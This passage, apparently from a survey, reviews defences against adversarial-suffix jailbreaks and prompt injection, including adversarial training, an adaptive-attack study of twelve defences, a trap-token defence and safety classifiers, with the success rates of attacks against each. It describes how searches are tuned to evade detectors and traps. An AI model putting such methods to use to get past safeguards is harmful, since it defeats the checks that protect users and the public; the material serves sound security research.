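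We found no published test of this kind of monitoring on suffix searches, so its detection and false-alarm rates are unknown. An attacker could split the queries among many accounts or run the whole search on an open model. Searching on an open model leaves no failed queries for the provider to detect, but the suffix must then transfer to the target model, and transfer was weak in the recent tests by Li and colleagues.

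### Training against known suffixes

Adversarial training adds attacked prompts, paired with the replies the model should give, to a model's training data. The best-known example among suffix defences is R2D2, a model from the Center for AI Safety trained to resist GCG. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that their attack on R2D2 reached a 100% success rate. The highest earlier rate they list is 61%, though it was measured on different requests.

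The attack succeeded mainly because of a template with an example of a compliant answer, and only partly because of random search. The template changed a part of the prompt that the training had not covered, so testing with GCG alone could not have revealed that weakness.

Kim and colleagues found that adversarial training could fail even against the attack it was built to resist. They had already trained three models to avoid the word "purple", but the models still used it on at least 96% of prompts with GCG suffixes. They then trained the models further on ten of these suffixes and tested them on ten others, which they had optimised before the extra training. All three models avoided the word every time. But when they ran GCG again on the retrained models, the models avoided the word on only 8.7%, 0% and 7.7% of prompts.

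The training did make the search more expensive. For one of the models, an instruction-tuned version of the original Llama, GCG needed:

| Version | Suffix length | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training against "purple" | 20 tokens | 100 |
| After training to avoid the word | 100 tokens | more than 500 |
| After further training on suffixes | 300 tokens | 2,300 |

An evaluation with the usual 20 suffix tokens and 500 search steps would have missed the attack and made the defence look effective. Llama-2-Chat was the hardest model to break. GCG succeeded only when Kim and colleagues ran the search without the chat format used in the model's training.

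### Twelve defences against adapted attacks

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues made the same point on a larger scale in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They chose 12 published defences, most with near-zero attack success reported in the original papers, and selected the attack they thought most likely to beat each one. They did not tightly limit computation, because they wanted to know whether a defence would hold rather than how much computation was needed to break it.

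RPO and Circuit Breakers are mainly defences against jailbreaks. Six others protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or message that the model reads while working for a user. The remaining four are detectors meant to block both kinds of attack, and Nasr and colleagues tested them on prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Result of the adapted attack |
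|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 96% to 98% success |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Emphasise the user's own instructions | Above 95% success |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains on attacks | 100% success |
| StruQ | Trains on attacks | Success in every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains on attacks | 96% success |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect malicious input | Above 90% success |
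| PIGuard | Detects malicious input | 71% success |
| Data Sentinel | Checks for a hidden key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the model | 76% success, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

The automated attacks all repeatedly propose prompts, score them, select which to keep and update the search. Simulated annealing does this with random proposals and the Metropolis rule for selection. Nasr and colleagues mostly used more sophisticated proposals. In one attack, they had a language model write prompts and trained it further on the scores. In another, a genetic algorithm used a language model to write the mutations. They also used gradients against RPO but describe gradient attacks on text as generally unreliable.

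The successful prompts published in the study are readable and often present the attacker's goal as a routine part of the task. The study is therefore strong evidence about adaptive attackers but provides little evidence about strings of arbitrary tokens, and it does not compare acceptance rules. Panfilov and colleagues later used gradient-based suffixes of arbitrary tokens to break a version of Meta SecAlign, one of these defences.

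All three defences that used training on attacks failed. Nasr and colleagues compare this to earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed collection of attacks did not generalise. Only training that searched for new attacks as the model changed gave meaningful protection there, and only against the type of attack used in the search.

They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the participants collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated genetic search succeeded in 69%. The search therefore missed attacks that people could find, but this does not show that a typical participant was better than the program. If 500 people each had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of them would succeed about 99% of the time.

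### A trap in the loss landscape

TrapSuffix, which Du and colleagues introduced in February 2026 and later renamed Snare, interferes with the attacker's search for a suffix. The defender chooses 100 rare tokens as traps and fine-tunes the model so that the search tends towards them. Strings containing traps should score well during the search but fail to produce harmful answers. If one does work, its trap tokens identify the prompt as an attack.

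Two of the training penalties shape the loss. Let S be a random suffix and S′ the same suffix with trap tokens inserted. With the published settings, the penalties are

P1 = max(0, loss(S′) − loss(S) + 0.42)

P2 = 2.0 − loss(S′)

P1 is zero only when the trap suffix's loss is at least 0.42 lower than the ordinary suffix's. P2 falls as the trap suffix's loss rises. While P1 is positive, the trap suffix's loss cancels out of the sum of the two penalties, leaving 2.42 − loss(S), so training raises the ordinary suffix's loss. Once the gap reaches 0.42, only P2 remains, and training raises the trap suffix's loss until the gap falls below 0.42 again. Together, the penalties raise both losses while keeping the trap suffix slightly more attractive to the attacker.

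Another penalty makes the gradient favour trap tokens, which can mislead GCG but not a search that ignores gradients. The last penalty makes the model answer trap suffixes with something harmless that isn't a refusal, so programs that stop when the refusal phrases disappear stop too early. All the apparent successes of AutoDAN, a genetic search, were false on Qwen and Llama, and 96% were false on Vicuna.

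Du and colleagues tested a trap-token defence against five attacks on three models, with 100 requests for each attack on each model. They report an average attack success rate of 1%, compared with 53% without the defence. Their abstract gives "below 0.01%", apparently because it treats the fraction 0.01 as a percentage. The 1% excludes harmful replies to prompts containing a trap token, which makes the prompt traceable. Including them brings the total to 124 out of 1,500, or about 8%. One attack designed for transfer obtained 91 harmful replies in 300 attempts, all counted as failures because the prompts were traceable. Tracing protects the user or the public only if the provider checks the prompt in time to withhold the reply.

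The fingerprint can also produce false alarms, because a single trap token is enough to flag a prompt. On Vicuna, at least one in ten samples of ordinary instruction text contained one, though the rates for Qwen and Llama were lower. Du and colleagues drew their training requests from the 100 they used for testing, so the results may not carry over fully to new requests.

In tests on Qwen, attackers who knew about the defence ran GCG while avoiding between 20% and 100% of the trap tokens, or ran it for up to 4,000 steps. None succeeded. But the test with avoided tokens used only 25 requests, so the true success rate could be as high as 11% at 95% confidence. GCG was also a weak attack in this setting, succeeding on only 4 of 25 requests (16%) before the defence was added.

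GCG's success rate stayed at zero when any one or two of the four penalties were removed, so the experiment cannot show that the traps stopped the attacks. Any fine-tuning might have made the model harder for GCG to attack, and a model given the same amount of fine-tuning without traps would be a useful comparison.

Annealing is more relevant to TrapSuffix than to the other defences, because TrapSuffix is designed to create local minima, which annealing was invented to escape. If leaving a trap raised the loss by 0.42, the Metropolis rule would accept the move 43% of the time at T = 0.5 and 1.5% of the time at T = 0.1. These rates are illustrative, since 0.42 is a training target and nobody has measured the barriers in the trained model. Du and colleagues did not include an attack with an annealing temperature. Escaping a trap would also help little if the loss were high everywhere else.

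### Classifiers on requests and replies

A classifier can check the request before it reaches the model, or the reply before it reaches the user. Suffix attacks leave the harmful request in plain words, which makes checking the request easier. In tests by Du and colleagues, WildGuard and GuardReasoner, two models trained to detect harmful content, cut the average attack success rate from 53% to about 1% or less. Llama Guard cut it to about 25%. These models needed roughly 14 to 29 gigabytes of extra memory and added 0.4 to 12 seconds per request.

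The attackers in those tests had optimised their suffixes against the chat model alone. To beat a classifier as well, a search has to lower two losses at once, which it can do if the classifier returns a graded score. Nasr and colleagues gave their search each detector's confidence score as well as its verdict, and obtained the success rates of 71% to over 90% in the table. A provider that returns only a refusal, without saying which component caused it, gives a search much less information. Nasr and colleagues did not measure how much that would reduce their success rates.

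The researchers think detectors are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks but are not a complete defence. Many of their successful prompts look harmless out of context, so a stricter detector would also block more legitimate prompts. The detectors they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and a provider's current system may combine several classifiers with other checks. The success rates therefore cannot be assumed to hold for models offered in late 2026.

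The advantage of checking the model's reply is that it does not matter how the attacker obtained it. In the task of Kim and colleagues, where the forbidden output is the word "purple", a program that blocks any reply containing the word defeats every suffix. Harm has no such exact definition. When Kim and colleagues filtered Llama 2's answers to reading-comprehension questions with the classifier from HarmBench, a standard set of jailbreak tests, it rejected 64.3% of them, and the model's score fell from 51.7% to 16.8%.

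An output filter can also look more effective than it is if the same classifier is used to score the results. Kim and colleagues filtered five models' replies with the tool that a toxicity benchmark uses for scoring, and every model's measured toxicity fell to zero. This was inevitable because the filter had removed every reply that the benchmark would have counted as toxic. Any harmful reply that the tool missed would have passed both the filter and the benchmark.
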